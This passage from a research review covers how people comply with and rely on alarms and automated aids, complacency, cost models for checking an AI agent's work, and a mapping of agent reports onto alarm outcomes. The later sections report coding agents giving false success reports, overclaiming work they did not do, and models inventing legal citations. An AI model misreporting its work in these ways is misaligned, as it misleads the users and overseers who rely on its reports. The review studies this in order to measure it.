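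The large gain in sensitivity is still hard to explain. The two systems were almost equally good detectors, and different pilots used them in separate experiments. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who responded later saw more of how a conflict developed and so judged it better, but average response times hardly differed. In a dissertation that Wickens supervised, Colcombe found the opposite effect on the other task, where aids with more false alarms led to more tracking error and less accurate working memory.

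Other laboratories have reported conflicting results on whether false alarms weaken reliance at all. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), 88 people did a flight task with warning systems that were right 60 or 90 percent of the time. False alarms affected their compliance but not their reliance. In an experiment that Rice published in 2009, people searched aerial photographs for weapons, and each kind of error weakened both responses, though false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance.

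One likely reason for the disagreement is that reliance is hard to observe. Researchers can see whether a person responds to an alert, which shows compliance, but reliance consists of not doing something, so they infer it from glances, tracking error or how long a person takes to notice a fault the alarm missed. Other factors can also affect these measures.

### Why false alarms might do more damage

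The usual explanation is that people notice false alarms but often don't notice misses. When burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, everyone in the kitchen knows at once that the alarm was false. If the detector stays silent while a cushion smoulders and goes out by itself, nobody may ever know. Dixon and colleagues suggest that obvious and annoying errors lower people's opinion of the whole aid, so they stop distinguishing between its alerts and its silences.

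In their own experiment, a red or green flash at the end of each trial revealed misses. Outside a laboratory there is usually no such feedback, so a person who never checks when the aid is silent will tend to overestimate how often its silence is right. They will still learn about its false alarms, because responding to one reveals the mistake.

Dixon and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that some of the harm may come from the interruptions themselves, whatever the person thinks of the aid. Their false-alarm-prone aid made announcements in 72 trials and their miss-prone aid in eight, and each announcement interrupted the tracking task.

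Researchers in Tel Aviv and Berlin tested whether the asymmetry would remain if both kinds of error were equally easy to see. They showed 60 students blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and asked them whether each grid contained a 3. Before each grid, the aid displayed a red box marked "target" or a green box marked "no target", so it was never silent. After each answer, the students learned whether they had been right. Unlike Dixon and colleagues, the researchers made both the alerts and the all-clears imperfect. They kept one predictive value at 0.90 and set the other to 0.75 or 0.95.

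The asymmetry remained. Changing the NPV did not significantly affect how students responded to red boxes, but changing the PPV affected how they responded to green ones. When the PPV was 0.95, a green box made students 0.94 seconds faster at correctly answering "no target" than they were without aid. When the PPV was 0.75, it made them only 0.42 seconds faster, although the green boxes were right 90 percent of the time in both cases. At the lower PPV, a green box also did not measurably increase students' tendency to answer "no target".

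So visibility can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people are more afraid of missing a real problem than of responding to a false alarm, so they stop accepting all-clears as soon as they have any reason to doubt the aid. The experiment had only 15 students in each group, so it can't rule out a smaller effect of misses on compliance.

### Ignoring alarms and checking them

Researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect when people respond slowly to alarms or ignore them after too many false ones. In an experiment published by Getty and colleagues in 1995, people responded quickly when at least 39 percent of the alarms were true but slowly when only 25 percent were.

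Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested whether the effect depends on people having no way to check. Their four experiments, with 256 participants, are the chemical-plant studies in which only the base rate of faults varied between groups. Participants did sums to order chemicals while an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product, showing a red light for a faulty container and a green light for a good one. The PPV of the red light was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the group. Participants first practised with feedback on 100 containers, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the system was right. Participants gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for either kind of mistake.

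In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check the alarms. By the second half of the session, they responded to only about 16 percent of the alarms when one in ten was true, and to almost all when at least seven in ten were true. Individual participants differed widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half of the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of their alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

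Ignoring alarms was reasonable here. If 30 percent of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person who ignores every alarm decides correctly 70 percent of the time. A person who responds to a random 30 percent of alarms, which psychologists call probability matching, is right only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 percent of the time. Probability matching does worse even though it seems like a fair compromise. The participants at this PPV who mixed their responses responded to 47 percent of the alarms, which would make them right about half the time. Manzey and colleagues think these participants were reluctant to ignore an alarm.

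False alarms did not weaken reliance in this experiment. When the green light was right at least 86 percent of the time, every participant accepted nearly all green lights, even in the group whose red lights were false nine times out of ten. But these participants had no gauge to check, so they could show distrust of a green light only by sending an apparently good container back for rework, a much bigger step than the extra glances in the drone simulation.

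The second experiment, with 80 new participants, let people check whether an alarm was true by opening a menu and calling up a heat image that was always accurate. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Among the 32 people whose alarms were true 10 or 30 percent of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second half of the session, and nobody ignored more than 90 percent. Most people checked almost every alarm.

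As a result, people made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They decided correctly after 98 percent of alarms when the PPV was 0.1, but after 87 percent when it was 0.9, because with the better system they often responded without checking. Checking took time. In the three groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less, participants ordered an average of 60.5 batches of chemicals, compared with 74.7 in the same groups of the first experiment.

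Participants were also more willing to risk responding to a false alarm than to risk ignoring a real one, even when the chance of error and the points at stake were the same. When 90% of alarms were real (a PPV of 0.9), many people responded without checking, which meant being wrong about one alarm in ten. Ignoring alarms without checking carried the same error rate when only 10% were real (a PPV of 0.1), but hardly anybody did so. This fits the suggestion by researchers in Tel Aviv and Berlin that people particularly dislike overlooking a fault.

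Longer checks did not change the pattern. In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds and involved two readings, but only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80 percent of their alarms. When Manzey and colleagues increased the workload in the last experiment by adding a third task, being able to check protected people less well from the cry-wolf effect. People seem willing to spend a fair amount of time on a check unless they are already overloaded, which is when they would most want an aid.

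Checking also made people more sensitive to misses. Without the heat image, participants treated green lights the same whether they were right 98 or 93 percent of the time. With the image, they checked noticeably more at 93 percent. Gérard and Manzey had reported a similar result in 2010. A fall in the NPV from 0.98 to 0.93 reduced reliance by about a quarter, while the PPV had to fall from 0.9 to 0.7 to reduce compliance by as much.

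People reacted about equally to misses and false alarms when the change in each error rate is measured as a ratio. When the NPV falls from 0.98 to 0.93, the share of silences that are wrong rises from 2 to 7 percent, a factor of 3.5. When the PPV falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the share of alerts that are wrong rises from 10 to 30 percent, a factor of 3. If the absolute drops in NPV and PPV are compared instead, people seem to have reacted more strongly to misses, the reverse of what Dixon and colleagues found.

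People may ignore an alarm that gives false alerts even if it is highly reliable overall. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants watched moving road scenes for hazards using warning sounds. Once the researchers introduced false alarms, participants ignored the sounds whether the system's reliability was high or low. Earlier driving studies often found that people followed warnings more when the system was more reliable, so this result may depend on the task.

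### Very reliable aids

An aid that rarely fails causes a different problem, because people stop looking for its errors. Researchers call this complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) sets out the usual definition, that a person is complacent if they monitor an automated system less often than they should and perform worse as a result.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. Students did three flight tasks at once, including monitoring a system that automation normally looked after. After about 20 minutes, students whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than students whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, students noticed the failures well whether reliability was constant or varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other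 tasks to do, much as the harm from unreliable aids does.

Complacency can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong alert or instruction even though other information contradicts it. In Meyer's terms, an omission error is reliance on an aid that stays silent when there is a problem. A commission error can be compliance with a false alarm, but it can also be following a recommendation to take the wrong action.

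Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how people respond to both missed events and wrong instructions. Eighty students tracked a moving circle with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six, so it was right 88 percent of the time. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

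Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 percent) of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent) of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65 percent) of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Participants underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events and that about 82 percent of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94 percent. They still followed it too often when it was wrong, so a survey of how much people trust an aid could give a very misleading picture of how often they check it.

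The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. On average, each error therefore reduced correct responses by about four times as much as each correct prompt increased them. The scoring exaggerates this difference a little, because any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, while most other events required the right button. Skitka also found no improvement in tracking, so the aid did not free attention for the other work.

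When Dixon and colleagues gave students an aid that missed most failures, the students overlooked only 5 percent of the failures it missed, whereas Skitka's students overlooked 41 percent. Dixon's students accepted 35 percent of the alerts from an aid that often gave false ones, while Skitka's students followed 65 percent of their aid's wrong instructions. The tasks differed, and Dixon and colleagues told students after every trial whether they had been right. But the contrast fits the pattern that people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

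This doesn't prove that the people with the better aid were careless. If an aid is right nearly every time and checking takes effort, a sensible person checks only occasionally and will miss some errors. To show complacency in the strict sense, a researcher must work out how often the person should have checked. Skitka's instructions about the gauges make the commission errors hard to excuse, because people could get the accurate reading at a glance, but the experiment did not establish how often they could look at the gauges without neglecting the tracking task.

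According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most studies also find that people follow good alarms too little. For example, the students who looked for the digit 3 never averaged a sensitivity above 2.33 with the better version of their aid. The aid's own sensitivity was 3.03, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time.

People who can't tell an aid's good advice from its bad can reject too much of the good and follow too much of the bad in the same session. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people received advice from an automated aid on which way to manoeuvre. They followed it 75 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent of the time when it was wrong. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly reduce how often they followed its wrong advice.

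## Decision analysis: what sets the reliability at which help pays

The crossover of 0.65 to 0.70 in the pooled studies is an average over tasks that had little in common. A short calculation of gains and losses shows why a crossover exists and why it should differ from task to task. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used such a calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. Their method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the gains from right decisions and losses from wrong ones, and the base rate of faults. The version below is for a task that a person can do alone or hand to an agent, and it adds a third choice of handing the task over and then checking the result.

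### Three ways to get a task done

The calculation uses six quantities. Two of the letters had other meanings in earlier sections.

- *p* is the agent's reliability, here the share of all the tasks it receives that it does correctly.
- *h* is the share of such tasks that the person gets right alone.
- *D* is the cost of doing the task by hand.
- *C* is the cost of checking the agent's result.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody notices in time.
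- *d* is the share of the agent's errors that a check catches.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do it alone | *A* = *D* + (1 − *h*)*L* |
| Accept the agent's work unchecked | (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Check it and redo what fails | *C* + (1 − *p*)[*dA* + (1 − *d*)*L*] |

In the last row, the person always checks the agent's work. If the agent was wrong, the check either catches the error, and the person spends *A* doing the task alone, or misses it, and the loss *L* follows. The calculation leaves out correct work that the person wrongly rejects and the time it takes to instruct the agent. It also assumes that the agent's final message gives no clue to whether the work is right.

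Setting the costs equal in pairs gives the reliabilities at which one choice overtakes another:

- Accepting beats working alone above *p* = 1 − *A*/*L*, which is the same as *h* − *D*/*L*.
- Checking beats working alone above *p* = 1 − (*A* − *C*)/(*dA* + (1 − *d*)*L*).
- Accepting beats checking above *p* = 1 − *C*/(*d*(*L* − *A*)).

The last of these follows because a check always costs *C* and, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, replaces a loss of *L* with a redo that costs *A*.

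Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 15 minutes to check, an unnoticed error loses 300 minutes, and the person gets 95 percent of such tasks right. Including the time lost to errors, working alone takes 60 + 0.05 × 300 = 75 minutes on average. If a check catches half of the agent's errors, working alone takes the least time when the agent's reliability is below 0.68, checking its work does from 0.68 to 0.87, and accepting it unchecked does above that. At a reliability of 0.80, for instance, the average times are 75 minutes for working alone, 60 for accepting and 52.5 for checking.

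These inputs are only illustrative, and changing one at a time moves the bounds a long way:

| Change to the example | Work alone below | Check | Accept unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A check catches 90% of errors | 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.93 | 0.93 |
| A check takes 45 minutes | 0.75 | never | 0.75 |
| An unnoticed error costs 3,000 minutes | 0.88 | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.99 |
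| An unnoticed error costs 100 minutes | 0.35 | never | 0.35 |
| The person alone is right 70% of the time | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.80 |

If a check takes 45 minutes, checking is never the best choice. In general, checking can be the best choice at some reliability only if *C* is less than *dA*(1 − *A*/*L*), which is about 28 minutes when a check catches half of the errors and about 51 when it catches 90 percent.

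There is no universal crossover because *h* − *D*/*L* depends on the task. An agent can be less reliable than the person by up to *D*/*L* and still be worth using unchecked, because it saves work. This allowance is large when the loss from an error is small compared with the work saved, but it almost disappears when the loss is very large, and the agent then has to be nearly as reliable as the person. The 0.75 in the third row comes from the particular inputs used there, and its closeness to the empirical figure is a coincidence.

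### Cheaper work can be worse work

The calculation weighs errors against time, so help can be worthwhile even though more of the finished work is wrong. With checking, the share of tasks done correctly is *p* + (1 − *p*)*dh*. At a reliability of 0.68, where checking becomes worthwhile in the first row, this share is 83 percent, compared with 95 percent for the person alone. To match the person's 95 percent, the agent would need a reliability of about 0.90 if checks catch half of its errors, or 0.66 if they catch 90 percent. The pooled studies measured how well people performed and did not count the value of the time saved, so their crossover is more comparable to these two figures than to the bounds in the table.

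Dividing the time an aid saves per task by the errors it adds per task gives the longest an error can take to fix before the aid stops saving time overall. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this calculation to an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes and added 0.245 errors per task, so the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 11.5/0.245 = 47 minutes to put right. Bad advice to a client probably does much more harm than the loss of 47 minutes' work.

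The cost of checking also limits how much time even a perfect agent can save. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, has estimates for an expert who gets a draft from a model, reviews it and redoes the task if the draft is unsatisfactory. According to Lijo, the experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. An expert who reviews every draft therefore can't become more than 3.7 times as fast, however good the drafts are. (The 109 minutes is the time experts spent grading, which may differ from the time they would spend checking work they were about to use.)

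The benchmark's researchers estimated a speedup of 1.12 times for one attempt by GPT-5, a model from 2025. They assumed that an expert would keep the 39 percent of drafts that graders preferred to an expert's own work and redo the rest from scratch. Lijo points out that the speedup could be as high as 3.56 times if the other drafts needed only trivial repairs. Both estimates assume that reviewers catch every error, so they leave out the harm from errors that reviewers miss.

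### Who pays for the error

The person who decides whether to check the agent's work often doesn't bear the whole loss from an error. In the example, suppose the agent's reliability is 0.60 and the worker bears only 100 of the 300 minutes lost to an unnoticed error. The worker's own expected loss is then 65 minutes for working alone, 48 for checking and 40 for accepting unchecked, so a sensible worker accepts. But when all 300 minutes are counted, the expected loss is 120 minutes for accepting unchecked and only 75 for working alone.

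In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this conflict with a similar model, in which workers also choose how hard to check. They prove that the worker's best choice is always one of three, with sharp boundaries between them, so a slightly more reliable AI can make a worker switch from doing everything by hand to accepting everything unchecked. This happens because the worker's net benefit rises or falls in proportion to the share of tasks they hand over, so handing over all or none is best. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster than this share, some workers hand over only part of the work and the change is more gradual.

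A better AI can therefore make the results worse. In Huang and colleagues' example, workers get 75 percent of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65 percent right. If the AI improves to 70 percent, some workers who are quick at the task but poor at checking stop doing it by hand and accept the AI's output. The share of their tasks done correctly then falls from 75 to 70 percent. These workers already know how reliable the AI is, so telling them would not help. Paying them to check its output could help, if the employer can observe the checking.

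### When the share of errors caught is not fixed

So far *d* has been a constant, but a person who expects few errors has good reason to check less carefully. Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance that the person has still not found it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Let *q* be the agent's error rate (1 − *p*), *R* the cost of repairing an error and *L* again the cost of an unnoticed one. Another minute of checking pays as long as

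*q* × e^(−*V*/κ) × (*L* − *R*)/κ > 1

The person should therefore stop checking when the share of drafts with an undetected error, *q* × e^(−*V*/κ), has fallen to κ/(*L* − *R*). With Lijo's example values of 5 minutes for κ, 10 for a repair (*R*) and 600 for an unnoticed error (*L*), that share is 5/590, or 0.85 percent.

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts with an undetected error |
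|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

The share of errors caught falls from 97 to 58 percent even though this person checks optimally. A better agent saves them checking time, but the finished work gets no more accurate until the agent's error rate drops below 0.85 percent, when they should stop checking. More errors get through when they are harder to spot. If finding an error takes 10 minutes on average instead of five, 1.7 percent of drafts go out with an undetected error even with the best possible checking.

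The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve, and with other curves the share of undetected errors no longer stays constant. But Lijo proves that for any curve, a person who underestimates the error rate checks no more than they should and lets at least as many errors through. In the example, a person who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of visible work per task, but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A person who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, it is therefore much safer to check too much than too little, although the complacency experiments suggest that busy people tend to check too little. Justifying a decision not to check also takes a lot of work. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, a person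 would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Lijo tested part of this theory by having a Claude model review short financial briefs written by a smaller model. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, and the reviewer could look up any of nine figures. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 600, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5 percent. The reviewer almost always looked up either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything somewhere between error rates of 2 and 5 percent. When Lijo told it that 3 percent of the briefs were wrong and the true rate was 30 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true rate, none did. Because the prompt supplied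 the time values, the result mainly confirms that the model can do the arithmetic, and people may behave differently.

The experiment also shows why a single value of *d* can mislead. In reviews limited to between one and nine lookups, the reviewer corrected 89 percent of the errors in which the draft gave another company's figure, an error that made the same number appear twice in the brief. It corrected only 44 to 67 percent of errors of other kinds, such as a figure from the wrong period.

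*d* is harder to estimate for people, because researchers need to know how the person and the AI each do alone. Huang and colleagues work through data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 right alone, the AI got 14 right, and the clinician with the AI got 15 right in about two-thirds of the time. Putting these results into the formula for checked work gives a *d* of 0.09. The estimate depends on a difference of one X-ray, and the clinician may have corrected several of the AI's errors while changing some of its correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues use it only to illustrate how to fit the model to data.

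### How well people combine their judgement with an aid's

The cost model has the person either accept the agent's answer or redo the work. Someone who can see the evidence can do better by weighing their own impression against the aid's. If the two judgements are independent and the person weighs them ideally, the combined sensitivity is

*d′* of the pair = √(*d′* of the person² + *d′* of the aid²)

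*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments, a total of 113 participants looked at images made of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. The split was always close to 52 to 48. An aid gave its answer before each image appeared, and the instructions correctly described it as right 93 percent of the time. After each of their own answers, participants learned whether they had been right.

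Participants had a sensitivity of about 2 alone, and the aid's was 3. An ideal combination would have reached about 3.6, or 96 percent correct. With the aid, participants reached only about 2.6, or 90 percent correct. They did better than without it, but they would have done better still to ignore the images and copy the aid. Bartlett and McCarley compared them with several simple strategies:

| Strategy | Participants' shortfall in *d′* |
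|---|---|
| Weigh both judgements ideally | 1.00 |
| Adjust one's own threshold ideally after the aid's answer | 0.69 |
| Always follow whichever is better, person or aid | 0.29 |
| Follow the aid in a random 93% of cases, oneself in the rest | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | −0.27 (they did better) |

The fourth strategy comes closest, but participants probably weren't using it, because they disagreed with the aid much more often than it predicts. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people demanded less evidence for an answer when the aid had given it, but shifted their threshold only about half as far as they should have. A model in which each person defers to the aid at their own fixed rate fitted the data equally well.

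In two of the experiments, the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence, which participants could have used to decide when to overrule it. They did no better than participants who saw only "orange" or "blue". Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 people. Their performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when they had most to gain from following the aid. A designer who makes an aid more reliable can therefore expect a smaller improvement than the formula predicts.

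The gap may be wider in realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people did even worse relative to the ideal than in earlier experiments with abstract images. The problem also seems partly specific to machines, since *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid did.

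### When the person and the AI share information

The formula for ideally combining a person's judgment with an aid's assumes that the two are independent. They were independent in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments because the computer generated the aid's evidence separately. A doctor and an AI that have read the same test results do not judge independently, so when they agree, the formula counts some of the same evidence twice.

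Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what happens when people overlook this. In their model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown number, each from a set of clues. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and it rises with the number of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each estimate is but combines them as if they had no clues in common. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the person's and τ_A the AI's, the average squared errors are:

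| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) |
| AI alone | 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) |
| Person with AI | 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A |

The term with λ is the penalty for overlap. If more than half of the AI's clues are old news to the person, a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse, because the little it adds doesn't make up for the double counting. A strong AI does better alone, because the person pulls its estimate back towards clues it has already used. When τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the formulas give these ranges for the AI's precision:

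| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1.00 | never | above 1.00 |

With an overlap of 67 percent, an AI only 10 percent more precise than the person should work alone. This upper threshold exists only because the person fails to allow correctly for the overlap. Somebody who did so would never do worse than the AI. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant in a given field while AI improves, because a better model draws more clues from the same pool, such as text on the web. They conclude that the AI alone will eventually do better than a person using its advice, unless people learn to use that advice properly. Their model compares accuracy but leaves out the time that either party takes.

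The model also assumes that people weight the AI's estimate by its precision, as if it were independent of their own. Bartlett and McCarley's participants gave their aid much less weight than that. Where overlap is high, underweighting the AI could partly offset the error of counting shared evidence twice, which would change the thresholds. Amin and colleagues did not test the model on data, and they leave measuring overlap in real work, such as medical diagnosis, to future research.

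## Conceptual analysis: an agent's messages compared with alarms

An agent does work and then reports on it, whereas an alarm only reports, so the agent's messages are the closest match to an alarm. If the event to detect is an error that matters in the agent's work, a success report is an all-clear and a request for help is an alert.

| | The work contains an error that matters | It does not |
|---|---|---|
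| Request for help | Hit: the user needed to know | False alarm: a needless question |
| Success report | Miss: a false success | Correct rejection: a true report |

Users comply when they look into a problem that the agent raises, and rely when they use the work unchecked after a success report. If Meyer's analysis applies to agents, false reports of success should reduce reliance and needless questions should reduce compliance. The loss of compliance might look different, though. A plant operator can ignore an alarm, but an agent often stops until it gets an answer, so a user who is tired of questions is more likely to approve whatever the agent proposes without reading it than to ignore the question.

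This mapping is an analysis, not an experimental result, though parts of it appear in existing work. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) scores a model's weather advice against official US alerts and counts both false reassurance and false alarms. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) sort agents' reports on incomplete file reviews into admissions, omissions and explicit overclaims. These roughly correspond to an alert, silence and an explicit all-clear. Other researchers apply signal detection to the person instead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human monitoring of AI as a detection task. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) count a hit when a person corrects an unsupported statement in an AI's text and a false alarm when the person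 changes a true one.

The mapping can be applied to the question-answering models in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) by counting a hedge as an alert. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers (the hit rate) and 11.1 percent of their right ones (the false-alarm rate). That makes *d′* about 0.54, half the sensitivity of the aid in Schuler's table. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time (the PPV), and unhedged answers were right 60 percent of the time (the NPV). As an alarm, hedging classified about 60 percent of answers correctly, compared with about 56 percent for an alarm that never sounded.

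### When the error and the all-clear share a cause

A worn bearing does not normally break the sensor that monitors it, but when an agent misunderstands a task, the same misunderstanding can spoil both its work and its report. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a user could not see all the findings in a security tool. The agent raised the default number of results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. The agent had overlooked that request, so its fix failed and its message was false.

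An agent can also correct its own mistakes before it reports, which a smoke detector cannot do. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 30 of 100 tasks, then notices and fixes 20 of them. The finished work still contains the other 10 errors, and the agent reports success on each of those tasks. Its hit rate is zero, even though it caught two-thirds of its mistakes. If it had asked for help with the same 20 instead of fixing them, its hit rate would have been 0.67. An agent can therefore have a low hit rate even if it is good at noticing errors. But a low hit rate does mean that most of the errors left in the work are ones the agent cannot detect, so its confidence is least informative on those tasks, where the user most needs it.

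Agents also depend on tools such as test suites and code scanners, and when these tools miss a problem, the agent's report can miss it too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether a language model looking for security flaws relies too much on a scanner's assurances, using terms from research on people and automation. The study of work reports includes 56 false claims in which an agent took a completed step or a narrow check as evidence that something worked. A successful build, for example, does not show that every button works.

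A report can also be false when the work is sound. An agent that claims to have read 40 files but opened only 30 has made a false report, even if the other ten contained nothing of interest. The table above would count that message as a correct rejection because the work contains no error that matters, whereas Smyth and colleagues would count it as an overclaim. *HINTBench* judges an agent's action and its later report separately when they occur at different steps.

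### Content that is neither silence nor alert

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular models, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different, wrong title. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious incident, in which lawyers filed a court brief that cited six cases invented by a language model.

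The lawyers went wrong by using an invented case, which is neither a warning nor an all-clear about somebody else's work. Their mistake resembles the errors of commission that followed wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe overreliance in terms of such errors. Meyer's distinction does not predict how these errors should change people's behaviour. In Skitka's task, the correct reading was on the same screen as the wrong instruction, whereas a lawyer has to search elsewhere to find out that a case does not exist.

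The comparison with alarms could still hold if each unhedged statement is treated as a separate all-clear. This works well for the airline agent's "refund of $686 processed to your card", which the customer can believe or check. But a long report then contains dozens of all-clears, some true and some false, so there is no single answer to whether the agent was right.

### What "percent correct" would mean

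An alarm is either right or wrong about a case, but an agent's output is often only partly right. In one HINTBench example, three files upload and two fail, yet the agent reports that all five were uploaded. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may accept one sentence of an answer and reject the next, or trust its general direction while doubting a particular fact, so the usual measures of agreement don't work.

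Whether an agent passes the 70 percent mark can depend on whether its reliability is measured per statement or per report. If a report makes 20 statements and each has an independent 98 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. Conflict Probe's reliability similarly depended on the choice of cases.

One possible rule is "an error that matters", which requires someone to decide beforehand what matters. A misspelt street name may be harmless in a summary but send a parcel to the wrong address. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging by outcomes instead, so that a person has relied too much if they relied on the model and did not get the result they wanted. This avoids grading sentences, but people who followed sound advice and were unlucky would also count as having relied too much. For comparisons with alarms, a rule fixed in advance is safer, even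 if it is crude.

### Who sets the threshold

A designer can make an alarm more or less cautious by changing one setting. An agent's readiness to ask for help results from its training, possibly without anyone having chosen it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this readiness in eight models. Each model predicted the outcome of a case, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the case to a person. If the penalty is *c* for handing over and *w* for a wrong action, a well-calibrated model should act only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*/*w*. When *w* is four times *c*, this threshold is 75 percent.

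DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's actual threshold, the accuracy at which it would hand over half the time, by telling it how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases and fitting a line to the results. The threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100 percent, so on the fitted line they would hand over most cases even if the rule were always right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

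Reasoning and further training can move these thresholds. When a prompt stated that errors cost four times as much, the small model Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 63.9 percent of the time, hardly more than the 62.0 percent without the statement. When it also reasoned at length before choosing, this rose to 78.8 percent. Further training on worked examples produced nearly perfect choices, but only when the prompt gave the accuracy. Without that figure, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent.

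The harder problem is that models often misjudge their own chances of being right. On average, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it expected to be right 80 percent of the time, close to its actual 78 percent. But on particular groups of cases, its implied estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a weaker model that can pass work to a stronger one, and the benefit there also depends on calibration. If an agent can't tell its good work from its bad, lowering the threshold for asking reduces false successes but also leads to many needless questions.

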